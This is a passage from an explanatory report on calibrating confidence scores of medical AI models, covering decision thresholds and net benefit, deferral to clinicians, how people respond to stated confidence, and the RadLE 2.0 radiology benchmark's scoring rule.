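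Some products show only a label or a coarse grade such as "high suspicion". Others give probabilities but not logits. Temperature scaling is still easy with probabilities, because dividing their logarithms by the temperature and applying softmax gives the same result as dividing the logits. If the product gives only the confidence in its top answer, isotonic regression or logistic regression on that number will still work.

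If a product gives only a label, the buyer can measure how often each label is right. If 40% of the scans it marks as "cancer" turn out to show cancer, the buyer can attach a probability of 0.40 to every such mark, but this does not separate the obvious tumours from the doubtful ones.

Models that answer in words can also output a confidence score, but recalibration can't do much if the score is nearly the same for every answer. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 96.8 out of 100 on its wrong answers about brain MRI scans, so its average on right answers could be at most 3.2 points higher.

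A buyer can also train a second model to predict when the first one is wrong. According to ICLR Blogposts, a model that estimates the chance that a classifier is correct need not share any parameters with it. The second model can therefore work from the image and the product's label alone. However, it has to learn from the product's mistakes, and a good product makes few. At an error rate of 5%, collecting 100 mistakes takes about 2,000 labelled scans, and the buyer may have to start again whenever the vendor updates the product. Insisting on access to the scores before signing the contract is usually cheaper.

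## Which decisions need calibrated probabilities?

How much calibration matters depends on how the scores are used. A hospital that recalls every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level needs correct probabilities. A hospital that passes the least certain scans to a radiologist mainly needs scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. If a doctor sees the score and then decides, how people interpret probabilities also matters.

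### Acting at a threshold set by costs

Suppose a screening clinic must decide whether to recall a patient for more tests. Let p be the patient's true risk of cancer, C_FP the cost of a false positive (recalling a healthy person) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (sending home someone with cancer). "Cost" covers any kind of harm, including money. A recall has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and sending the patient home has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Recall is therefore the better choice when

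p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, or p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a clinic considers one missed cancer as bad as 19 false alarms, it should recall patients whose risk is above 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. That includes a patient with a true risk of 0.08. If the model scores that patient at 0.02, the clinic wrongly sends them home. The expected loss from that decision is 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 false alarms, compared with 0.92 for a recall.

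The right threshold depends on the patient and the treatment. For ADNEX, the model of ovarian tumours from the first section, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for recommending more extensive surgery. A clinician who uses a 40% threshold would accept three unnecessary operations for every two that find a cancer. More effective treatments justify lower thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Its benefit equals its harm for patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack, so the threshold for prescribing it is 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

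Some researchers instead choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity (the share of sick patients the model flags plus the share of healthy patients it does not flag). Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two shares as equally important and implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence of the disease. In the ADNEX data, that threshold would be 49%, higher than any the clinicians considered reasonable.

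A model can have higher accuracy and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a clinic recalls patients whose predicted cancer risk is above 0.05, a threshold that treats one missed cancer as equally harmful as 19 false alarms. Of 100 patients who each have a risk of 0.08, about 8 have cancer. If a model correctly scores them all at 0.08, the clinic recalls everyone, which produces 92 false alarms and an accuracy of 8%. If a model scores them all at 0.02, the clinic recalls no one and accuracy is 92%, but the 8 missed cancers are as harmful as 152 false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy an improper measure at most clinical thresholds, because its expected value is not best when the model reports the true probabilities.

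### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale. With n patients and a threshold of t, it is

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of sick patients the model flags, and FP is the number of healthy ones it flags. The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative, so it is 1/19 at a threshold of 0.05. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cancers per 100 patients with no false alarms.

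Miscalibration can change which patients a clinic recalls. In a hypothetical example, a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 800 have a cancer risk of 0.01, 150 a risk of 0.08 and 50 a risk of 0.40, and 40 of them have cancer. One model reports these risks correctly. A second underestimates them, at 0.002, 0.02 and 0.14. A third overestimates them so much that even the 800 low-risk patients score 0.06. All three models rank the patients identically, so they have the same AUROC, but with a recall threshold of 0.05, each would lead the clinic to recall a different set of patients.

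| Scores or policy | Cancers recalled | Healthy people recalled | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32 | 168 | 0.023 |
| Too low | 20 | 30 | 0.018 |
| Too high | 40 | 960 | −0.011 |
| Recall everyone | 40 | 960 | −0.011 |
| Recall no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The low scores lose a fifth of the net benefit, although they are wrong by less than 0.03 on average. Nearly half of that average error comes from the 50 high-risk patients, whom the clinic recalls anyway. An overall figure such as ECE cannot show whether the errors lie near the threshold, where they change decisions. With the high scores, the clinic would do better to recall nobody than to use the model.

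Because reasonable thresholds vary, statisticians plot net benefit across a range of them as a decision curve, and compare it with the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which 10% of men with raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, have an aggressive tumour. At a threshold of 10%, using their risk model instead of giving every man a biopsy is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any more cancers. At thresholds below about 2 or 3%, giving every man a biopsy has the higher net benefit.

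A decision curve can help when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two prostate cancer risk models, Sunnybrook and PCPT. Sunnybrook had the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor could not choose between them using either property alone. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) also recommends net benefit for decisions with a clear threshold, because predictive accuracy alone does not establish clinical usefulness.

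Choosing the range of thresholds still requires judgement. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30 for sending breast cell samples to an expert. At 0.05, one missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals, and at 0.30 it counts as much as about 2.3. *Circulating Thioredoxin 1 as an Adjunct to Mammography for Breast Cancer Detection* uses a range that starts at 0.01, where one missed cancer counts as much as 99 unnecessary follow-ups.

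Estimates of net benefit are also noisy when the disease is rare. In the invented clinic, the difference in net benefit between the correct scores and the low ones depends on 12 cancers. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, just as a commuter would take the bus route with the shorter average time.

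A clinic with labelled cases can sometimes avoid the problem by moving the cut-off. With the low scores, any cut-off between 0.002 and 0.02 would recall the same patients as a cut-off of 0.05 on correct scores. But this fixes the decision for only one trade-off between missed cases and unnecessary recalls. A doctor who discusses risk thresholds from 5% to 40% with different patients would need a separate cut-off for each threshold, and finding them all amounts to recalibrating the model.

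### Passing doubtful cases to a person

In deferral, the system keeps the cases on which it is most confident and hands the rest to a person. If a radiologist has time to reread 5% of scans, the hospital can send the 5% with the lowest confidence scores. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, used this rule in a pilot study of a language model that reads MRI reports, passing on the 30 least certain predictions, about 5% of the test set.

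If the hospital wants a certain accuracy on the cases it doesn't defer, it needs either calibrated scores or labelled data. ICLR Blogposts gives the example of a classifier that is right on half of all images, with calibrated scores of 0.6 for one half of the images and 0.4 for the other. Deferring every image that scores below 0.5 raises accuracy on the rest to 60%.

In the first section's example, the overconfident model scores half the images at 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and scores the other half at 0.7 and gets 20% right. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only the better half. But a user who wanted 80% accuracy and had no labels would see an average confidence of 0.8, keep every image and get 50% accuracy. Calibrated scores would average 0.5, so the user could tell without labels that keeping every image would give only 50% accuracy.

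Labelled cases can replace calibration for setting a threshold, because rescaling all the scores without changing their order only moves the threshold. Collecting the labels takes work, though. With 500 labelled cases above the threshold and an error rate of 5%, the standard error of that rate is about one percentage point. A hospital with this many labelled cases could also use them to calibrate the model by fitting a temperature.

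Calibration matters more when the hospital weighs the cost of a review against the cost of an error. If the reviewer is always right, the hospital should defer a case to the reviewer when (1 − confidence) × the cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the hospital should defer every case with confidence below 0.95. An overconfident model would leave too many errors unreviewed.

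Strong and colleagues write that calibration improves the order in which a system defers cases, while ICLR Blogposts treats calibration and error detection as separate properties. Both can be right, depending on which score the developers recalibrate. Strong and colleagues' system starts from the probability of a disorder and defers the cases closest to 0.5. Suppose a model understates every patient's odds by a factor of four. A patient with a true probability of 0.5 then scores 0.2, and one with a true probability of 0.8 scores 0.5. The system defers the patient who scores 0.5 first, although the other patient's diagnosis is more uncertain. Correcting the disorder probabilities would fix the order, but temperature scaling would not, because with two labels it never changes which cases are closest to 0.5.

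Correcting scores separately for different groups can also change which cases a system defers first. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time at one hospital and 60% at another, a shared system should defer the second hospital's cases first, but the uncorrected scores rank both hospitals' cases equally.

Clinicians seem to want AI agents that prescribe drugs to hand a case to a clinician when their calibrated confidence falls below a threshold. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed clinicians about this mechanism, and 67.4% of respondents would not permit prescribing agents without it. Respondents also rated an agent with calibrated confidence as safer than one without it. They disagreed about who should set the threshold, but only 5.3% wanted AI companies to do so. The survey collected opinions about prescribing and did not measure safety.

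### Do better-calibrated models find more of their own errors?

A risk-coverage curve shows how well deferral would work. Coverage is the share of cases the system keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. Testers remove the least confident cases step by step and plot the risk at each level of coverage. Model B from the first section makes 110 errors on 1,000 scans, so its risk is 11% at full coverage. If it defers the 200 scans it scores at 0.65, its coverage falls to 80% and its risk to 5%. Some researchers instead plot accuracy against the share of deferred cases, which gives the same information.

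The risk-coverage curve depends on both a model's accuracy and how well its scores pick out errors. A more accurate model starts with a lower risk, so its whole curve may be lower even if its scores are no better. To assess the scores separately, testers compute an AUROC for error detection, which measures how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones, instead of diseased patients from healthy ones. A hospital choosing a complete system still needs the risk-coverage curve, because it has to deal with the remaining errors, whatever their cause.

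In the main comparison on medical images, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine confidence measures on six datasets, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs, breast ultrasound images and microscope slides. The simplest measure was the softmax score of the chosen label. Others averaged the predictions of several networks, repeated the prediction with parts of the network randomly switched off, compared an image with similar training images, or trained a second network to estimate how reliable the first network's answer was. To keep the comparison fair, they used the same architecture and training settings wherever they could.

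No measure consistently beat softmax, and repeating most of the comparison with two other architectures gave the same result. Averaging networks improved classification on all six datasets but did not consistently improve error detection. Several of the methods had improved calibration in earlier work, so the researchers concluded that better calibration does not ensure better error detection.

In a simulation, two models gave identical answers, but one was perfectly calibrated and the other squeezed the same probabilities into the range from 0.9 to 1. Their expected calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, respectively, but both had an error-detection AUROC of 0.82.

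Softmax helped detect errors, but not well enough to rely on. Its AUROC for error detection exceeded 0.75 on every dataset, but at a threshold that kept 80% of the right answers, the system also kept a large share of the wrong ones on most datasets. The network designs dated from 2015 to 2017, and the tests covered only familiar kinds of images, so the ranking of methods may not hold for newer models.

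Later evidence supports this. In the 2026 ultrasound audit described in the previous section, the networks with lower ECE before scaling were worse at giving their mistakes low confidence. ICLR Blogposts also notes that label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less certain targets, can improve calibration while making errors harder to detect. Some models' confidence scores barely vary, which leaves little basis for ranking their answers. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a model working alone gave all its wrong answers the maximum confidence of 10 out of 10, so any threshold that caught those errors would also defer every right answer.

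### How doctors and other users respond to confidence

A confidence score may also go to a person who sees every case and makes the decision. Its value then depends partly on whether that person takes it into account. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and its influence depended heavily on the quality of the explanation.

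Confidence mattered more in a chest imaging study published in *Radiology* in August 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, Jiyoung Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital gave ten readers 100 cases, with suggestions and reasons from a language model. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right in 27%.

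The odds of successful collaboration were 3.82 times as high when the model's confidence was high, and 2.06 times as high when readers had more expertise. Model confidence had a weaker effect on experts. Better-written explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but also raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by a factor of 1.71. In one case, four of five readers accepted the model's persuasive argument for the wrong type of chest tumour. Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

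The study does not show that better calibration would have helped, because the researchers observed the model's confidence without varying it independently. A model is probably more confident on easy cases, where readers also do well. In the brain tumour study, radiologists with a model's support became more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The model's own confidence was useless for spotting its errors, so this benefit cannot have come from well-calibrated scores.

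Most experiments that vary an AI's calibration have tested members of the public. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the American city in a photograph, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

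| Average confidence | Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points |

Overconfidence in the AI raised the rate at which people followed wrong advice from 28% to 41%, and only 26% of those who used the overconfident AI noticed the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About 74% then recognised the overconfidence. They followed less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice. Their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, which was not significantly better than without the warning. This suggests that warning users about miscalibration is a poor substitute for giving them correct scores.

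People get better at interpreting an AI's confidence scores with practice. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used only an AI's confidence score to judge whether it was right, with feedback after each of 50 trials. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident AI, and from 62% to 86% with the standard one. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an intercept and a slope on the log-odds scale, the same form that medical statisticians use to correct a model, so the participants were in effect recalibrating the scores themselves.

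When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. The experiment was easier than clinical work because participants got immediate feedback, had no other tasks, and saw scores that separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and never receives one for most patients who are sent home.

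Even a correct probability may not have the intended effect. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Under the formula and average American setting used in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), people respond to a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and to a stated 5% as if it were about 11%. Participants in the study saw forecasts of rain or loan repayment. Calibration alone did not bring their decisions closely into line with the forecasts, but adjusting the calibrated numbers to offset this distortion did. Participants reported the same level of trust either way. However, decisions that follow a forecast more closely aren't necessarily better, and the adjusted numbers are no longer calibrated.

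### Can exaggerated confidence improve decisions?

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) presents the strongest challenge to calibrated advice. Participants answered questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and income, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The advice came from averaging earlier participants' answers, but the researchers presented it as an AI's. It was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

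People changed their answers only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small model of this behaviour and used it to find the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. Their formula multiplies the advice's log-odds by one number and adds another, which makes the advice look more certain without changing the label it recommends. In new experiments, the exaggerated advice improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, its advantage over unaltered advice was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

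The result is real, but it depends on the advice being more accurate than the people receiving it. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% of the time. Always following the advice would have given them 90% accuracy, so almost any encouragement to follow it would help. The benefit was indeed larger on the two tasks with the most accurate advice.

The AI and people were more evenly matched in Li and colleagues' city experiment, at 70% and about 65% accuracy. Working with the AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, to about 77%, which is better than either alone. People can only achieve this by following the right suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones, and overconfidence made that harder. A radiologist working with a model of similar skill is in much the same position.

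Exaggeration also distorts ambiguous cases most. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula, adding 1 to the log-odds keeps the displayed confidence at 73% or higher. If the model had no preference between two diagnoses, the doctor would see a fairly confident call and lose the warning that the case needs more attention.

The benefit may also fade as users adapt. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers and assumed people would not adapt. But Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials. Users who discover that a vendor has inflated the confidence scores may discount them too much. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test their method on clinicians. They acknowledge that it can mislead users and say it is not currently suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues add that a company could use the same technique to steer people towards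 choices that harm them.

### When there is no time to hand over

Deferral works only if someone can review the case before the decision is due. A radiologist can reread a scan the next day, but if a driver needs five seconds to take over a car travelling at 108 km/h, the car covers 150 metres in that time. The system has to act on the scores it has for any obstacle closer than that.

When an autonomous car detects a possible obstacle, it can brake hard, slow down a little or wait for the next camera frame. Each action is justified at a different probability of an obstacle. Needless hard braking may cause a collision from behind, whereas slowing down a little does little harm and is worth doing at a much lower probability. These thresholds also change with speed and with the distance to the vehicle behind. Engineers could tune one threshold on labelled drives without calibrated scores, as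 a hospital can, but they can hardly do so for every combination of speed, road and traffic. If the probabilities are calibrated, engineers can instead calculate the threshold for each situation from the harm each possible mistake would cause.

The car can also consult other sensors. In a passage that ICLR Blogposts quotes, Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely more on these for braking when its detection network is not confident. How much more depends on the actual probabilities. Suppose the camera system gives a probability of 0.98 that the road is clear, and the radar gives 0.30. If an obstacle was as likely as not beforehand and the two sensors err independently, one can multiply their odds:

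(0.98/0.02) × (0.30/0.70) = 49 × 0.43 = 21

If the camera and radar together give odds of 21 to 1 that the road is clear, the chance of an obstacle is 4.5%, and a car that brakes at 5% drives on. But if the camera is overconfident and its score should have been 0.80, the combined odds are 1.7 to 1 and the chance of an obstacle is 37%. The camera's inflated score outweighed a radar warning that should have stopped the car. In fog or heavy rain both sensors may fail together, which would make even the corrected figure unreliable.

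ICLR Blogposts criticises Guo and colleagues' passage for blurring the distinction between calibration and the ability to detect individual errors. That criticism applies more to their other example, in which a diagnostic network passes uncertain cases to a doctor. There, a hospital can rank its cases by the network's confidence and use labelled data to set the cut-off. Combining sensors requires the probabilities themselves to be correct. The detector must also distinguish blocked roads from clear ones, or the car will brake either for every scene or for none.

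## How do rankings of medical imaging models change when confidence counts?

Most leaderboards for medical imaging models rank them by accuracy, which doesn't reflect how sure a model was of its wrong answers. One radiology benchmark, RadLE 2.0, ranks the same models by accuracy, by confidence-weighted points and by how well they hand over doubtful cases, and a different model leads each ranking. In smaller comparisons of specialised classifiers, the models also change order when calibration counts. Many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, though, and which model comes first can depend on how confidence is obtained or scored.

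### From RadLE 1 to RadLE 2.0

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared leading general-purpose AI models with radiologists on 50 deliberately difficult cases (CT, MRI and X-ray images). CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India, released this first version of the test in September 2025. The test counted only whether the diagnosis was right.

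Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Google's new model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. Its lead over the trainees was only three cases out of 50. Three further runs through the developer interface gave 29.5, 26 and 30 points out of 50, so the model's accuracy varied by eight percentage points across those runs.

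Suvrankar Datta, who leads CRASH Lab, told the medical broadcaster ReachMD that the models answered confidently even when they did not know the answer, whereas an unsure doctor would ask a colleague or look the case up. The lab therefore changed the test. In RadLE 2.0, released in July 2026, models and radiologists could answer "I don't know", and they rated their confidence in each diagnosis they gave from 0 to 4. The new version has 200 cases, and the lab tried it on 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes three indices, each with a different leader.

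| Index | What it measures | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| RadLE-A | Accuracy over all 200 cases | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) |
| RadLE-C | Right and wrong answers, weighted by stated confidence | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| RadLE-H | Reliability of the answers given, share of cases answered, and handover of uncertain cases | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) |

CRASH Lab treats RadLE-C as the main index. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on it, and Claude Fable 5 scored 758. The best models came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, so most of the radiologists' advantage came from knowing when to be confident.

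A less accurate model can rank higher when confidence counts. Suppose a right answer at full confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" earns nothing. One model answers all 200 cases at full confidence and gets 110 right, for 200 points. Another gets 100 right and 30 wrong, also at full confidence, and answers "I don't know" to the other 70, for 700 points. According to CRASH Lab, several of the 16 models would likewise have scored much better by answering "I don't know" more often. The open-weight models and those trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case, and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

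Scores can also fall below zero. A model with GPT-5's 30% accuracy on the first version would score −800 points if it answered every case at full confidence, while a program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0.

Two hundred cases are still too few to separate models with similar scores. For a model that is right on about 70% of cases and always fully confident, the standard error of the total score is about 130 points. Although the error is smaller for a model that often declines to answer, and comparing models on the same cases removes some of the noise, a 50-point lead could easily disappear with another set of cases. The order at the top may also be out of date already, because developers have released newer models since July. CRASH Lab plans to keep adding models.

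The radiologists' score is a reference point, not a standard of good calibration. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Guetta, 2026), a report on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study of difficult X-ray cases by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. The participating professionals were right about 37% of the time but remained very confident. On RadLE-C, a reader with that accuracy who was always fully confident would lose 2.6 points per case on average.

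### Does RadLE 2.0 reward honest confidence?

Datta explained the scoring to ReachMD as the confidence level multiplied by +1 if the answer is right and by −1 if it is wrong. Let c be the stated confidence and p the true chance of being right. The expected score is then

p × c − (1 − p) × c = c(2p − 1)

If p is above 0.5, the bracket is positive, so the expected score is highest at c = 4. If p is below 0.5, the best choice is c = 0 or "I don't know", both of which score zero. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are never the best choice. A radiologist who is 60% sure and one who is 99% sure would both maximize their expected score by claiming full confidence.

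The index is therefore not a proper scoring rule. It rewards a model when its confidence correctly indicates whether a prediction is more likely right than wrong, but reporting the probability more precisely either leaves the score unchanged or lowers it.

Whether the official points table has this flaw depends on a detail that neither Datta nor The Decoder gives. With four points per case, 200 cases can yield only 800 points, not 2,000. If CRASH Lab simply multiplied everything by 2.5, the flaw remains, because a common factor does not change which level is best. The Decoder writes that a confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right one earns, but it does not list the middle levels. Those could make a difference. One can build a table with the same top level and the same maximum of 2,000 that does reward honest answers. Let the levels 0 to 4 stand for probabilities q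 of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and award

right answer: 10(2q − q²)  wrong answer: −10q²

The expected score is 10[p² − (p − q)²], which is highest when q is as close as possible to p. The score is the Brier score with its sign reversed, shifted so that a confidence of zero gives a score of zero.

| Level | Linear: right / wrong | Best when p is | Quadratic: right / wrong | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
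| 0 | 0 / 0 | below 0.5 | 0 / 0 | below 0.125 |
| 1 | +2.5 / −2.5 | never | +4.4 / −0.6 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 2 | +5 / −5 | never | +7.5 / −2.5 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 3 | +7.5 / −7.5 | never | +9.4 / −5.6 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 4 | +10 / −10 | above 0.5 | +10 / −10 | above 0.875 |

Suppose a model is right on 60% of 100 harder cases and 90% of 100 easier ones. If it reports level 2 for the harder cases and level 4 for the easier ones, it gets 900 points under the linear table. If it overstates its confidence on the harder cases by reporting level 4 throughout, it gets 1,000. Under the quadratic table, the first set of reports gets 1,150 points and the second still gets 1,000.

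The linear rule can put models in the wrong order even if nobody trains a model on this index, as when the honest model in the example loses 100 points. Training on the rule would make the problem worse.

As Datta describes it, RadLE-C's score also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that was right on 138 of the 200 cases and claimed full confidence every time would get 760 points, slightly more than Claude Fable 5, even though its confidence ratings would give no information about which answers were right.

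The linear rule also assumes that one wrong diagnosis cancels out one right diagnosis. If a confident misdiagnosis does three times as much harm as a correct diagnosis does good, a model should answer only when p is above 0.75. The quadratic table is even more lenient, since a hesitant answer has a positive expected score even at p = 0.3. To make abstaining the better choice when p is below 0.5, a benchmark could subtract 2.5 points from every attempted answer, right or wrong.

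CRASH Lab has published charts of how many right and wrong answers each model gave at each confidence level. Anyone can use those counts to rescore the 16 models with a proper scoring rule and see whether Claude Fable 5 still leads. The lab has also announced a full scientific paper, which should give the definitive points table.

### Thyroid cells and breast images

Classifiers built for one task produce a probability for each label, so testers can measure their calibration directly. In *An early evaluation of MedSigLIP in thyroid cytology*, Poyrazer and Erten (2026) compared four image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Three were trained on ordinary photographs, and the fourth, Google's MedSigLIP, was trained on medical images and their descriptions. They left the encoders unchanged and trained the same small classifier on top of each.

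The task was to sort 1,804 microscope images of thyroid cells, one per patient, into benign, suspicious and malignant. "Suspicious" is an official category for samples that look like cancer but do not meet all the criteria, and 60 to 75% of nodules in this category turn out to be malignant. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 score combines the share of images with that label that the model finds and the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct.

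| Encoder | Macro-F1 | ECE | Share of suspicious cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 0.845 | 0.052 | 0.800 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.836 | 0.025 | 0.808 |
| ResNet50 | 0.829 | 0.044 | 0.756 |
| ViT | 0.817 | 0.082 | 0.786 |

EfficientNet came first on macro-F1 and third on calibration. Its macro-F1 lead over MedSigLIP was 0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.026, and Poyrazer and Erten estimate that their test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.024 or more. The difference in calibration looks more reliable. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.01 to 0.02 on this many images, so MedSigLIP was close to the best measurable result and ViT was far from it. Bins of equal size gave nearly the same values, and MedSigLIP also had the lowest Brier score. A hospital choosing between the top two would have good reason to decide by calibration.

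MedSigLIP was also the least certain on the suspicious cases, where its probabilities had an average entropy of 0.470, compared with 0.387 for EfficientNet and 0.364 for ViT. Higher uncertainty is desirable on ambiguous inputs, but the dataset has only one label per image, so it cannot show whether MedSigLIP was unsure about the same slides as the pathologists. MedSigLIP made only slightly fewer errors than EfficientNet on these cases, calling 15 of the 541 suspicious samples benign, compared with 17 for EfficientNet.

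It is less clear that medical training caused the better calibration. MedSigLIP's input images were twice as wide and twice as high as those given to the other encoders. Poyrazer and Erten also do not report any recalibration, and in the ultrasound audit in an earlier section, fitting a temperature to each network could reverse this kind of calibration ranking. A buyer with 1,804 labelled images could fit a temperature for EfficientNet and might well get the better macro-F1 and a similar ECE.

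In *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer*, Nayak and Panicker (2026) tested simple statistical classifiers on three tables of patient or tumour measurements, and neural networks on two sets of tissue images and one set of 780 ultrasound images. The best networks correctly classified 97.88% of the tissue images and 92.00% of the ultrasound images.

Networks pretrained on other images were well calibrated on tissue images. A network trained from scratch was less well calibrated, as were some networks on the small ultrasound dataset. On tabular data, logistic regression, gradient boosting and random forests were the best calibrated, while decision trees and naive Bayes did less well.

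A decision tree can be overconfident because it splits the training cases into ever smaller groups. Once a group contains only cancers, the tree gives a probability of 1 to every new patient who falls into it. Naive Bayes can be overconfident because it treats all measurements as independent evidence. Suppose the radius and the perimeter of a cell nucleus each point to cancer with odds of 4 to 1. The two are nearly the same measurement, so the probability should stay near 0.80, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and gives 0.94.

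High accuracy also limits how much overconfidence can raise ECE. A model that is right on 97.88% of images has an ECE of only about 0.02 even if it gives every image a confidence of 1. A very accurate model's low ECE is therefore partly a result of its accuracy, and does not show that the model is less confident on the few images it gets wrong.

### Getting a confidence score out of a chatbot

Models that answer in words have no single built-in confidence score for a diagnosis. RadLE 2.0 prompts the model to state one. Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often it gives the same answer. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on 94 multiple-choice quizzes from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine.

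Each quiz had five possible answers and usually three or four images. Four models answered each quiz 20 times, giving a confidence from 0 to 100% each time. On the first attempt, Gemini-3-Pro was right on 74.5% of cases, GPT-5 on 67.0%, Claude-4.5-Sonnet on 48.9% and GPT-4o on 43.6%. The society's subscribers, mostly radiologists and trainees, had a median of 59%.

Han and colleagues derived five confidence scores from these answers:

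- the confidence stated in the first answer;
- the average confidence stated whenever the model gave its most common answer;
- the share of the 20 attempts that gave the most common answer;
- an entropy score, 1 − H/log₂ 5, where H is the entropy of the 20 answers in bits;
- a "Top Weighted Score", which multiplies an answer's share of the attempts by its average stated confidence and takes the highest result.

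For example, if a model gives 20 answers, 12 of them A with an average confidence of 80% and 8 of them B with 90%, A gets 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 and B gets 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36. The Top Weighted Score is the higher of the two, 0.48.

The table compares the two most accurate models. AUROC here is for error detection.

| Confidence score | ECE, Gemini-3-Pro | ECE, GPT-5 | AUROC, Gemini-3-Pro | AUROC, GPT-5 |
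|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stated | 0.208 | 0.176 | 0.532 | 0.719 |
| Average stated | 0.216 | 0.172 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Share of attempts | 0.168 | 0.206 | 0.790 | 0.740 |
| Entropy score | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.779 | 0.755 |
| Top Weighted Score | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.826 | 0.767 |

Gemini-3-Pro has the lower ECE with two of the five confidence scores, and GPT-5 does with the other three. Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the method used to obtain its confidence, so calling one model better calibrated means little without naming the method.

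Repeated sampling made the largest difference for Gemini-3-Pro. Its first stated confidence was almost useless for spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.532, but the share-of-attempts score reached 0.790. For Claude-4.5-Sonnet, the first stated confidence (0.706) did at least as well as any of the sampling scores. For GPT-4o, every score was weak, with no AUROC above 0.63.

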